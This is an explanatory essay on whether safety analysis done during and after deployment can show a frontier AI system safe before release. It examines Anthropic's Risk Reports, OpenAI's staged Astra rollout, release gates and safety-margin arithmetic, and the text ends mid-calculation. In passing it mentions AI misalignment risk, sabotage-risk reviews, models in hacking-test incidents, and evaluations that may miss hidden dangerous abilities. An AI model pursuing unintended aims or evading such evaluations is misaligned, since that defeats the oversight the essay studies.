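# Can safety analysis that runs alongside deployment show that an AI system is safe before release?

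## What the question asks, and when each safety claim is made

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop them. Each company tests its models for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, adds protections, and publishes some account of the results. *Safety analysis* is gathering evidence about a system's risks and drawing a conclusion from it. Companies traditionally did this before *release*, when people outside the developer get the model. They now also do it throughout development and after release, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes. Anthropic has also begun to publish Risk Reports, which assess all its covered models every three to six months, whether or not a launch is near. *Parallel analysis*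 is safety analysis that is still under way, or that appears on its own schedule, while people are already using the system.

Critics hold that an assessment a company finishes after release cannot have shown that the system was safe to release. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the policy behind the Risk Reports has "no pre-deployment gate mechanism" and that outside reviews of the reports look likely to come too late.

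Defenders answer that a launch date is a bad deadline because it forces evaluators to do weeks of work in days. They add that a capable model can do damage inside the company before any launch. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson, who told the news site Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

### From training to monitoring

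A developer first trains a model on large amounts of text, then on tasks where the developer scores the model's attempts. During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called *checkpoints*. Testers work with one of these checkpoints, which may differ from the version that customers later get.

The developer's own staff usually have the model before anyone else. *Internal deployment* is their use of it for real work, and its use by the company's own systems. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that the most advanced systems often go into internal use first, and that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on releases.

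*Pre-deployment evaluation* is testing before release to learn what a model can do, how well its protections hold and how it behaves. Developers compare the results with *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which their policies call for stronger safeguards. A *safeguard* is any measure that lowers the risk from a capable model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, using classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), limiting access or monitoring. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, compared twelve developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found capability thresholds in nine of them and conditions for halting a deployment also in nine.

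The decision to release comes next. Ziosi and colleagues describe the usual order in risk management. An organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk in advance and compares its analysis with them. If the risk is too high, it adds protections and assesses again, and it releases the product once the risk is acceptable. A *release gate* is a rule that the developer must meet a stated condition before releasing a model. In a *staged rollout*, the developer gives a small group access first and then widens access in steps. At release, the developer usually publishes a *system card*, a document about the model's tests and safeguards, and from then on it monitors use for signs of misuse or misbehaviour.

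OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed this process in the summer of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the release was delayed over the model's hacking skills. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra models had to pass alignment evaluations (tests of whether a model keeps to what its developer intends) before staff could use them, and then go through a period of restricted use before becoming widely available inside the company as coding agents. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyber capability in the company's policy. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, starting with businesses, as Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported, with automated monitoring of all outside use in which the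 model operates tools.

### What "safe" means, and what it takes to show it

Nobody can show that a model will never cause harm. Other dangerous industries do not try to show this for their products, and many use safety cases instead. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Definitions for AI also refer to a setting. *Safety Cases* (2024), an early proposal to bring the method to AI, requires the developer to argue that a system is "unlikely to cause significant harm" in a particular setting. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) requires an argument that the system is "acceptably safe for a given context of operation".

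Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) sketch a numerical example of this in *Safety cases for frontier AI*. Their imaginary developer offers a model online to anyone with a free account, while an AI assistant watches for abuse and flags it to staff. The developer considers the risk unacceptable if the system has a one in ten million (10⁻⁷) or higher chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The safety case allows for a year of improvement from better prompting and tooling, and for some further training. Once the model improves beyond that allowance, the developer must write a new case. Such an allowance is a *safety margin*, which is how far capability can grow beyond the last assessed level before the existing safeguards are no longer enough.

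Calling an AI system "safe" means that a given version of the model, with given safeguards and users, carries a risk below a given level over a given period. If any of these changes, the old argument may no longer apply. For example, a model that is safe for fifty vetted testers may be unsafe as a free download.

*Establishing* safety in this sense requires evidence and argument strong enough to convince a competent reader who starts by assuming the system is unsafe. Buhl and colleagues explicitly treat a system as unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe. Clean test results meet that burden only if the tests would probably have caught the danger. Six days after release, OpenAI added a similar note to the Astra card, saying that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

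In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who come from safety engineering, complain that much work on AI safety cases treats a system as safe because its developer found nothing wrong with it around deployment. Aircraft systems, they write, are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". On their account, a safety case begins with development and runs until the system goes out of service. This gives some support to both sides of the dispute over parallel analysis. Work after release is normal in aviation and nuclear power, but there it continues an argument that already existed on the day of release.

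Demanding a guarantee of safety is different from demanding adequate evidence in time. A guarantee would exclude the possibility of harm, which no method can do; Ziosi and colleagues point out that even a good safety case cannot rule out unknown risks. Adequate evidence in time means evidence of a stated strength by a stated date. A developer can fail to provide that evidence even if the model turns out to be harmless, and a flaw or damage that appears three months after release does not by itself prove that the evidence at release was poor. Saying that no one can guarantee safety therefore does not answer a critic who asked only for adequate evidence by release day.

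### Three claims in one phrase

"Shown to be safe before release" runs together three claims:

1. The system was in fact safe: in the setting of its release, the risk lay below the stated level.
2. The developer had good grounds, at release, for believing so.
3. People outside the developer could check those grounds at release.

One of these can easily be true without the others. A developer may happen to release a harmless model without testing it. Even careful testing may miss a rare fault, leaving the developer with good grounds for a false belief that the model is safe. A developer may also have excellent evidence that no outsider can see.

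Suppose a couple buy a house without a survey, and three months later a surveyor finds the roof sound. They can now be fairly confident that it was sound when they signed, but they didn't know that at the time. For an AI system, let S be the statement that it was safe at release, E the evidence the developer had that day, and F the evidence that came in afterwards. The developer had good grounds for release if P(S | E) reached the confidence the decision required, say 95%. Later work may raise P(S | E, F) to 99%, but it doesn't change P(S | E). If P(S | E) was 60%, the release was a gamble, even if the system was safe.

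A safety report published after the release can still show that there were grounds for the safety claim at the time, if it contains test logs and a signed memo from before the release. It can't provide outside checking before the release, because readers who first see the evidence after the release had no chance to object to it before then.

In practice, outside checking at release is limited. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that system cards can give little detail about how developers reached their results. Some outside groups test models before release, but they get little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates models' biological capabilities, agreed on five business days with Astra, narrowed its assessment to fit, and got four. According to the standard SecureBio reports against, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

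### Four dates

For any release one can ask when the developer gathered its evidence, when it drew its conclusion, when it decided to release, and when the system first reached people it could harm. If the developer acted on good grounds, the dates fall in that order:

evidence ≤ conclusion ≤ decision ≤ first exposure

A report's publication date shows only when outsiders could start to check its claims. Anthropic says its Risk Reports give the safety profile of its models "at the time of publication", which may not be close to any release.

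On 1 September, two days before Astra's release, OpenAI announced its conclusion that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". In the same announcement, it wrote that it was still carrying out a new wave of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break the safeguards), so some evidence was still arriving. It left the fuller results to the system card, which it published on the day of release, so outsiders got the details no earlier than the first customers got the model.

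OpenAI then changed some of those details. On 4 September, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had raised some of the published figures and was still changing others. On 22 September, nineteen days after release, OpenAI corrected Astra's results on HealthBench, a test built on health questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. That error has no bearing on the cyber threshold, but it does mean that anyone who checked the card on release day saw some wrong numbers.

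First exposure can be the hardest of the four to identify. Before Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos model, it gave access to what it called "a small set of external customers". The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that this might already have counted as a public deployment, in which case Anthropic's policy required it to publish a discussion of the risk immediately. The developer's own staff are exposed to a model even earlier.

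### A worked timeline

In a hypothetical case, a developer tests a checkpoint on days 0 to 10, releases the model on day 14 with a short system card, and publishes its full report on day 90.

| Day | What happens | What the developer knows | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Testing begins | What earlier models and the training run suggest | Nothing about this model |
| 10 | Testing ends | How this checkpoint did on these tests | Nothing |
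| 12 | The safety team writes a memo: the risk is acceptable | The same results, now with a conclusion | Nothing |
| 13 | Managers decide to release | The same | Nothing |
| 14 | Release, with the system card | The same | The card's summary |
| 15–89 | Customers use the model and the analysis goes on | Also new experiments, and whatever monitoring catches | The card, and their own tests of the released model |
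| 90 | The full report appears | All of the above | The report |

What the report can support depends on when the work it describes was done. If it only writes up the tests from days 0 to 10 and the memo from day 12, it is good evidence that the developer had its grounds on day 14, though outsiders could not begin to examine them in full until 76 days after release. If the decisive experiments ran on days 40 to 70, they may show that the model was safe, and that it was also safe on day 14 if the developer has since changed neither the model nor its safeguards. But the managers did not have those results on day 13.

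One case falls in between. On day 60 an analyst goes back to raw data from day 8 and finds a strong argument for safety that nobody had noticed. The company had the data at release, but the managers made their decision without the argument. This argument seems to belong with the later experiments, as evidence that the system was safe but not as a reason the managers had for releasing it.

The report may also show, for example, that the tests missed a dangerous ability, which customers will by then have had for 76 days. Whether the developer had good grounds on day 14 is a separate question, and answering it would require examining how thorough the tests on days 0 to 10 were.

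Defenders of parallel analysis complain that assessments at release are rushed, and they have some evidence. Anthropic had one of its own models review the alignment section of the card for Claude Opus 4.7. The review described the assessment as produced under time pressure, with some questions still open, and the company broadly agreed, according to the technology site All Things How. A report on day 90 can be much better than a card on day 14 because there has been more time to do the work. Anthropic publishes both. Mowshowitz grants that the Risk Reports are in addition to the assessments at release, and that a new model also calls for an update to the last report. When a developer works this way, a dispute over the grounds for a release has to be about the evidence behind the card and the update, because the managers could not have read a full report that came months later.

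## Safety reports written on their own schedule, alongside deployment

Anthropic's Risk Reports are the main working example of safety analysis that runs alongside deployment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, sets the rules for them. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 to introduce the reports and has revised it four times since. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July.

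### How the reports work

Each report describes Anthropic's models as of a *coverage date*, which may be up to 30 days before publication. It must cover every model Anthropic had publicly deployed by that date. It must also cover models that only Anthropic's staff were using if Anthropic judges that they pose significantly greater risks than the models in earlier reports. The relevant risks are misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, and automated research, where AI speeds up the development of more AI. The report must cover any internal model that does large-scale research with full autonomy.

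For each model, Anthropic describes the tests and the safeguards. It then estimates the remaining risk of catastrophe and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. It must also discuss whether the decisions it has made since the last report to deploy new models internally look reasonable given what it has learned in the meantime.

Anthropic's own experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then give final approval and decide what the findings mean for the company's plans. The report then goes to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that can appoint some of the directors. Their approval is required only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose.

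Outside review is compulsory when Anthropic has both concluded that a model in the report has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and left so much out of the public version that a reader could not judge the conclusions. The threshold is roughly that AI could replace all the company's researchers or is doubling the pace of AI progress. The Trust can also ask for a review. The reviewer gets a nearly complete copy within a week of the board getting its copy, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. Since the board gets the report after the chief executive has approved it, even a compulsory review can start after the main decision. Anthropic writes that it will try to move towards finishing outside reviews before the board's review.

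The policy also requires some analysis between reports:

| Event | What Anthropic must publish | When |
|---|---|---|
| The regular schedule | A Risk Report on all covered models | Every three to six months |
| Anthropic publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has analysed in public | An analysis of that model's risks | When it deploys the model |
| Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than all those it has analysed in public | An analysis of that model's risks | Within 30 days of the determination |

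None of these rules requires a full Risk Report before a release. The analysis at deployment can be part of a system card, and a new model needs this analysis only if it is sufficiently more capable than models Anthropic has already analysed. Under version 3.0 of the policy, new models were compared only with those in the latest Risk Report. Models analysed in system cards now count too, so each card can raise the capability level at which the next analysis is required. Four releases that each improve capability by 25% produce a 2.4-fold improvement overall, although each step is modest. This does little harm if every card contains a sound analysis, but models analysed in a hurried card also become part of the baseline.

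### Two reports and the reviews that followed

Anthropic published the first Risk Report under this policy in late February 2026. The second, the August *Risk Report* (2026), came out on 14 August with a coverage date of 15 July. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 between those two dates, so when the report came out, customers were already using a model that it did not have to cover.

The August report covered an unreleased model, which Anthropic called Model 2. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. If Anthropic had published safety information only when it released a model, outsiders might have learned nothing about Model 2.

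The report also showed that for eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic had run its contractors' conversations with its models without the filters that block help with biological weapons. There were 133 million such exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The filters were still off when Anthropic published its February report. The longer investigation found this gap in the safeguards, but readers did not learn of it until August.

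After releasing those models, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The new rating was available before the release of the next versions, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic repeated it in their system card and explained that recent incidents in hacking tests had made the company less certain.

Outside reviews took longer still. METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports three times in 2026, using material that the public cannot see. The first review covered the report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) published it on 12 March, 29 days after the report. The second covered the February report's argument that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) published it on 8 May, about ten weeks after the report. In that second review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in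 the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote that it did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion and that it expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

The third review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came out on 5 November, 83 days after the August report and 113 days after that report's coverage date. METR agreed that the July models had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold at the time. By the time the review came out, Anthropic had finished training newer models, with Model 3 completed in August or September and Model 4 in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

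Anthropic changed its position on its threshold for automated research that month. It was about to sell shares to the public and had to describe its risks to investors. On 2 November, it told them that it might soon meet the threshold and that it had in the past noticed such an acceleration in research only after it happened, according to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), a news briefing. On 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it judged that this model did not meet the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. The next day, it announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company as saying that it based this on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

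These events expose a weakness in the rule on outside review, because one condition for a compulsory review is that Anthropic itself concludes a model has crossed the threshold. If METR's suspicion about July is right, the company could fail to notice when the rule begins to apply. The weakness did no harm here because METR reviewed the August report anyway. It is also unclear whether Anthropic would now have to commission a review of a report on its current models, because it based the November determination on future models.

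A review can also leave outsiders with little to check. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review and from a longer study of AI progress that METR published the same day. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions in the study made METR's work harder for others to check. He defended them, saying that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

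### The objection that the reports come too late

Mowshowitz objects that a report every three to six months comes too late for many models, because Anthropic releases one about every two months. He also objects that no release has to wait for a report, so a bad finding would not block one. He describes the policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Because Anthropic can change the policy whenever it likes, he thinks readers mostly have to trust the company.

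The pace of releases supports him. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at the start of September. Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026) reported that Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. Both came after the August report's coverage date.

The first objection applies mainly to the third of the three claims in "shown to be safe before release", that outsiders could check the developer's grounds at the time. Nobody could have used the August report to object to Mythos 5 before its release in June. The report's date doesn't settle the other two claims, and Anthropic's managers had the work behind the system card when they decided on the release.

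A separate complaint, that reports block nothing, concerns what happens when the evidence is bad. A company could publish a thorough and timely report that gave strong reasons to doubt a model's safety, then release the model anyway. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer can change its plans after such a report, but the policy mostly leaves that decision to them because Anthropic dropped its general commitment to hold back models without adequate safeguards.

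In his August post on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz wrote that he had been wrong to be sceptical of periodic reports, because Anthropic was revealing alarming things that it did not have to disclose. He still found a month-old coverage date too old, though he wrote that it would have seemed fine a year earlier.

Safety engineers were making a similar complaint long before anyone wrote safety reports about AI. Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor who studies accidents in complex systems, made it in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She warned that people whose job is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She also objected to leaving safety work until after the design, when changes are expensive and the engineers have a finished product to defend. She wanted engineers to look for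 hazards from the start and design them out.

A well-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft whose safety case was written in the early 2000s, after the Royal Air Force had flown it for more than thirty years. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after a fuel leak, and all fourteen people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the safety case had missed the danger. Many of the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for so long.

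The Nimrod safety case was a parallel analysis, written while crews were flying the aircraft. Every uneventful month made it easier to believe what everyone wanted to believe, that the aircraft was safe. An AI company could make the same mistake with a model that millions of people use without visible disaster. Anthropic at least avoided this in August, when it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment. But Leveson's criticism that safety arguments come late applies just as well to a system card published on release day, or to an argument started two weeks before launch, because by then the developer has trained the model and wants to sell it.

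### The defence: rushed work and convenient conclusions

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, has argued against tying transparency requirements to releases. AI companies are in a great hurry when they launch models. If a launch has to wait for a safety document, he expects heavy pressure to finish the document on time, even if its quality suffers. The rush would also waste the time of safety researchers, who have other useful work to do.

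Greenblatt also thinks most of the risk probably comes from internal deployment. Someone could already have stolen the model by the time it is released. A rule that applies only at release may lead people to act as if the earlier period were safe. It could also miss a company that keeps a far more capable model to itself. Greenblatt would prefer quarterly disclosure, or disclosure within about a month of a release, plus a separate rule for powerful unreleased models. He is not certain about this, and he allows that tying requirements to releases may still be right if no other way of imposing them proves workable.

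His argument is about when companies should *publish* information. It mainly concerns whether outsiders can check a company's grounds, and he would accept later checks if they were better and also covered internal models. It is not a reason for a company to release a model before finishing its own analysis.

Anthropic's history supports the point about rushing. Its first policy called for a round of testing every three months. According to Anthropic (2026), one round finished three days late, and testers used the extra time to get more out of the models, which improved the evaluations. In October 2024, the company lengthened the interval to six months, saying that under the shorter one teams had been favoring frequent tests over thorough tests and better methods.

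But the deadline that caused this rush was a scheduled date that wasn't tied to a launch. A fixed schedule can also rush people if its dates are close together. Anthropic introduced the coverage date in July 2026 partly so that its staff would no longer have to add recent events to a Risk Report at short notice. This makes the report easier to write but gives readers older information. Allowing more time reduces the rush but delays the reports, and the two sides disagree about how much delay is acceptable for a given gain in quality.

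Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the February rewrite of Anthropic's policy, defends it on other grounds. By Mowshowitz's summary, he thinks specific commitments were a mistake and favours ambitious goals that the company may miss. One of his concerns is the pressure to reach convenient conclusions. If a model can be released only when its evaluators call it safe, everyone who wants it released has a reason to pressure them. Evaluators can report a serious risk more freely if the company doesn't have to stop as a result. Karnofsky also wants companies to start managing risks early and improve their methods as they go, rather than wait to perfect them.

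The freedom that Karnofsky values exists because the reports don't block releases, which is what Mowshowitz objects to. A company could try to keep the reports honest and still have them affect releases by giving the release decision to people who gain nothing from it, but under Anthropic's policy the chief executive decides.

The Risk Reports give Karnofsky some support. In August, Anthropic disclosed the missing filters and raised a risk estimate, neither of which helped its image. But METR found the February report's conclusion about automated research too weakly supported, although no launch depended on it. Even when a report has its own schedule, a company still has reasons to reach conclusions that reassure customers, investors and regulators. As for improving through practice, METR's reviews did lead to revisions, which is a reason to expect better grounds for later releases, though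 not for earlier ones.

### How much delay a safety margin allows

A company that reports on a schedule uses results from an earlier model as evidence about a later one. Greenblatt points this out and considers it acceptable as long as progress is slow and steady and the safeguards have some safety margin. He would like the safeguards to be good enough for any model the company has a reasonable chance of training within the next several months, ideally six.

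A little arithmetic shows how much room this takes. Let C be the last level of capability that the company assessed, and M the highest level at which its present safeguards are still good enough. Suppose capability doubles every d months. After t months it has reached C × 2^(t/d), and the safeguards are good enough while this is no more than M. So the delay since the last assessment can be at most

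t = d × log₂(M/C)

If the safeguards can handle twice the assessed capability, M/C is 2 and the logarithm is 1, so the company has one doubling time, d, before it needs a new assessment. Recent estimates suggest that the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, doubles about every four months. At that pace, the company has about four months. The table compares that pace with one twice as fast.

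| Months since the last assessment | Growth in capability, doubling every 4 months | Growth in capability, doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 4 | 2-fold | 4-fold |
| 6 | 2.8-fold | 8-fold |
| 7 | 3.4-fold | 11-fold |

The last row matters because of the coverage date. A report can be 30 days out of date on the day it appears, and the next may not appear for another six months. Just before then, the latest full report can describe models from about seven months ago. Safeguards that can handle a twofold increase would have reached their limit three months earlier. Even with a report every three months, the gap can reach four months, which is when those safeguards reach their limit. The analyses that Anthropic owes between reports shorten the gap if it does them well and publishes them on time.

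The formula makes the problem look more precise than it is, because a company doesn't know any of the three numbers well. If its tests understate what a model can do, the true C is higher than the measured C. If it is 1.4 times as high and the doubling time is four months, the error uses up almost two months of the allowance.

The doubling time can also change. The Indian Express reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models had been improving since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. If the dangerous abilities sped up by the same factor, a margin meant to last six months would last a little over three. Anthropic has admitted that it once noticed an acceleration only afterwards, which is worrying because the company could keep using the old value of d after it had stopped being true.

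M is probably the hardest to estimate. Anthropic's first policy required tests to leave room for a sixfold increase in *effective compute*, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in how well developers use it. The company dropped this requirement in October 2024 because evaluation science was not mature enough to predict the right margin with confidence. The formula also assumes gradual growth, but Anthropic's August report acknowledges, as a limitation of its argument on misalignment, that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

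Task length is only a stand-in for danger. A model that can do longer programming jobs may be no better at helping someone make a pathogen, or a small improvement in ability may supply the last step an attacker was missing. Task length also doesn't measure who can use the model or what it can reach, and danger depends on both. Abilities do not all rise together. Mythos 5 scored lower on the test of standing in for researchers than the older Mythos Preview, which got 54.8%. No single C describes such a family of models, so a company would need a separate margin for each kind of danger.

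The margin argument is still useful because every method of assessment depends on it at some point. Greenblatt notes that Anthropic's earlier policy, under which a company test before release could trigger stronger security, also relied on a margin, since the model needed protection from theft as soon as it existed and the test came later. A company could avoid this by assessing a model before training or internal use begins. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a law requiring this at the end of November. Greenblatt doubts that requirements at the start of internal use would work well, because they would add to the rush.

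A published margin could let outsiders check a release in advance. Suppose a company explained in March which test scores would show that a model had become too capable for its safeguards, and then in May released a model that scored below that level. Outsiders would have had two months to look for flaws in the reasoning, though they would still need to trust the test results or see them before the release. A report that only describes the current models gives them much less to check in advance.

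### Late documents and the Mythos dispute

Before Anthropic introduced Risk Reports, arguments about timing were usually about system cards. Google released an experimental version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model on 25 March 2025 without a model card, Google's name for a system card. A Google executive told the technology site TechCrunch that the company had tested the model for safety and would publish the card once the model was generally available. This defence depended on treating an experimental release as less than a full one. Google published a card in mid-April, about three weeks after the release. It may well have had adequate grounds for releasing the model in March, but people could use the model for those three weeks without being able to read the evidence.

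The argument over Claude Mythos Preview a year later also depended on what counts as a release. Anthropic started using the model internally on 24 February 2026, the day version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect. On 7 April, it announced the model and published an analysis of the model's alignment risks. By then, some outside companies had been using the model for several weeks. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that the company probably broke one of its timing rules and possibly broke another.

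The stronger accusation is that the early outside access already counted as a public deployment. In the system card, Anthropic cited its rule on public deployment to explain why it was publishing the analysis. Yet only its launch partners and about 40 other organisations could use the model at that point, and according to the forum post, this step was no different in principle from the launch partners' earlier access. One commenter thought "public" more naturally meant that anyone could use the model. On that reading, neither step counted, and the passage in the system card may have been left over from an earlier draft. Another commenter was tired of this kind of defence and thought Anthropic should stop making ambiguous commitments.

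The second accusation is about the 30-day rule. Anthropic had used the model internally for 42 days when the analysis appeared. But the 30 days start when Anthropic *determines* that an internal model meets the conditions, and the policy set no date for that determination. If Anthropic determined this after 8 March, the analysis was on time. The model may also have fallen outside the rule, which at the time applied to internal models with "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models". In the April analysis, Anthropic rated the risk from the model's misalignment as very low but higher than for previous models. The forum poster could not decide whether such an increase was "significant" and guessed that Anthropic would say it was not.

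If Anthropic broke either rule, outsiders got the analysis later than it had promised. Anthropic also admits in the post that it "was not aware of the level of risk" when it first chose to use the model internally, which matters more for judging the company's own grounds for that decision.

Anthropic has since reworded these rules, but version 3.4 still doesn't define public deployment or set a deadline for deciding whether an internal model meets the conditions. The company can therefore make that decision late and still publish on time. The forum post suggests counting any access outside Anthropic as public deployment and requiring the company to make the decision about an internal model before its staff start using it.

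## Release gates in company policy and in law

A Risk Report can warn that a model is dangerous without stopping anyone from releasing it. A release gate is meant to stop them.

Whoever designs a release gate must decide what condition the developer has to meet, what evidence counts towards it, who judges whether the developer has met it, what happens if the developer hasn't, and who may release the model anyway. For example, a company might require any model that can help with biological weapons to have safeguards that defeat nearly every attempt to get such help. It might accept two weeks of attacks by outside experts as evidence and let a safety committee judge the results. If the safeguards fail, engineers could improve them and the experts could try again. The board might be allowed to waive the requirement in an emergency.

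A weakness in one part of a gate can make the whole ineffective. If the chief executive can waive a strict condition at will, the gate is only advisory. If the condition is only that the developer publish its test results, the developer can meet it even when the results are terrible. Many company gates apply only to models that have reached a capability threshold. If tests wrongly place a dangerous model below that threshold, the gate doesn't require anyone to check whether the model's safeguards are good enough.

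### How low the risk has to be

Let p be the probability that releasing a model now causes serious harm, L the cost of that harm, and B the benefit of releasing now instead of waiting. The developer should release now only if

p × L < B

Suppose waiting three months would forgo a benefit of 1, and the harm, if it happened, would be 1,000. Release is then worthwhile only if p, the probability of the harm, is below 1/1,000, or 0.1%. At 0.05%, the expected harm from release is 0.5, which is worth accepting for a benefit of 1. At 0.3%, it is 3, and the developer should wait.

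B is usually much smaller than the model's total benefit, because people can still use the model after the delay. A model that will save many lives over ten years may lose only a small part of that value if it is released three months late.

The rule is based on the assumption that waiting would remove most of the risk. If three months of work would cut the probability from 0.3% to 0.05%, waiting avoids an expected harm of 2.5 and gives up a benefit of 1. If the same work would cut it only to 0.25%, waiting avoids 0.5, so the delay isn't worth it. The developer then has to ask whether to release the model at all.

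The limit also depends on whose losses count. If a company would get the whole benefit of an early release but bear only 1% of the harm, its L is 10, and judging by its own interests it should release at any probability below 10%. The limit for society as a whole is a hundred times stricter. So it matters who makes the decision, even if everyone is honest about the evidence.

### Who has to prove what

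A developer can at best defend a range for p. If the 0.1% limit falls inside that range, the decision depends on who bears the burden of proof.

| Plausible range for p | If the developer must show that p is below 0.1% | If objectors must show that p is above 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% to 0.05% | Release | Release |
| 0.02% to 0.5% | Wait | Release |
| 0.2% to 1% | Wait | Wait |

Someone who only wanted to minimise expected losses could average over the range without assigning a burden of proof. But outsiders have reason to distrust the developer's average, because the developer holds most of the evidence and gains from the release. Putting the burden on the developer also gives it a reason to narrow the range, whereas a developer can benefit from not investigating if the burden lies with objectors.

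Companies place the burden of proof differently, sometimes through a single verb. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI explained in September that a model at that level, given the right tools, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI was taking the possibility seriously before it had proof. Anthropic's strictest promises, by contrast, cover only "highly capable" models, meaning those that Anthropic *concludes* have crossed its threshold for automated research, so they don't apply while Anthropic is unsure.

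The strength of proof matters as well. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch complained that OpenAI's rules on safeguards don't commit the company to much, because they mostly leave out how sure it must be that the safeguards work. Without a stated standard, two managers could agree that a risk is small enough when one means 0.1% and the other 5%.

### The charge of unwarranted confidence

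The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from superhuman AI, has published a broader critique of company policies. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, examines the policies of five developers, in versions from December 2023 to March 2025. The paper presents its authors' views, not the institute's.

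They argue that a company should estimate the total risk of its activities and halt any approach whose risk exceeds its expected benefits. This would require estimating how likely the company is to overlook a kind of danger, how likely its tests are to miss a dangerous ability, and how likely its safeguards are to fail. None of the five companies stated how much remaining risk it would accept or described a process for assigning it a probability.

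The companies instead listed the dangers they could foresee and planned for those, which leaves out whatever nobody thought of. Anthropic's policy at the time required a compelling case that no unevaluated threat posed a substantial risk. Yet the company made no commitments about highly persuasive models, saying it did not understand persuasion well enough. Collman and colleagues would have accepted an argument that the risk from persuasion was below some stated percentage, but they don't think that not understanding a danger is a reason to leave it out.

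They also object to how the companies interpret their tests. A high score shows that a model has an ability, but a low score may only mean that the testers failed to bring it out. They therefore add the missing qualifications to sentences from the policies, changing models that "pose" a risk to models that the company *assesses* to pose one. OpenAI's 2023 policy allowed it to investigate an alarming result further and overrule it, but gave it no way to detect a falsely reassuring one, and a company that rechecks only alarming results will approve releases too often.

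A small calculation shows how much the missed cases can matter. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 2% chance that its new model has a dangerous ability which the safeguards cannot contain, and that releasing such a model would certainly cause the harm in the example above. The tests find the ability 90% of the time when it is there and never give a false alarm. They come back clean. The probability that the model has the ability anyway is

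(0.02 × 0.1) / (0.02 × 0.1 + 0.98) ≈ 0.2%

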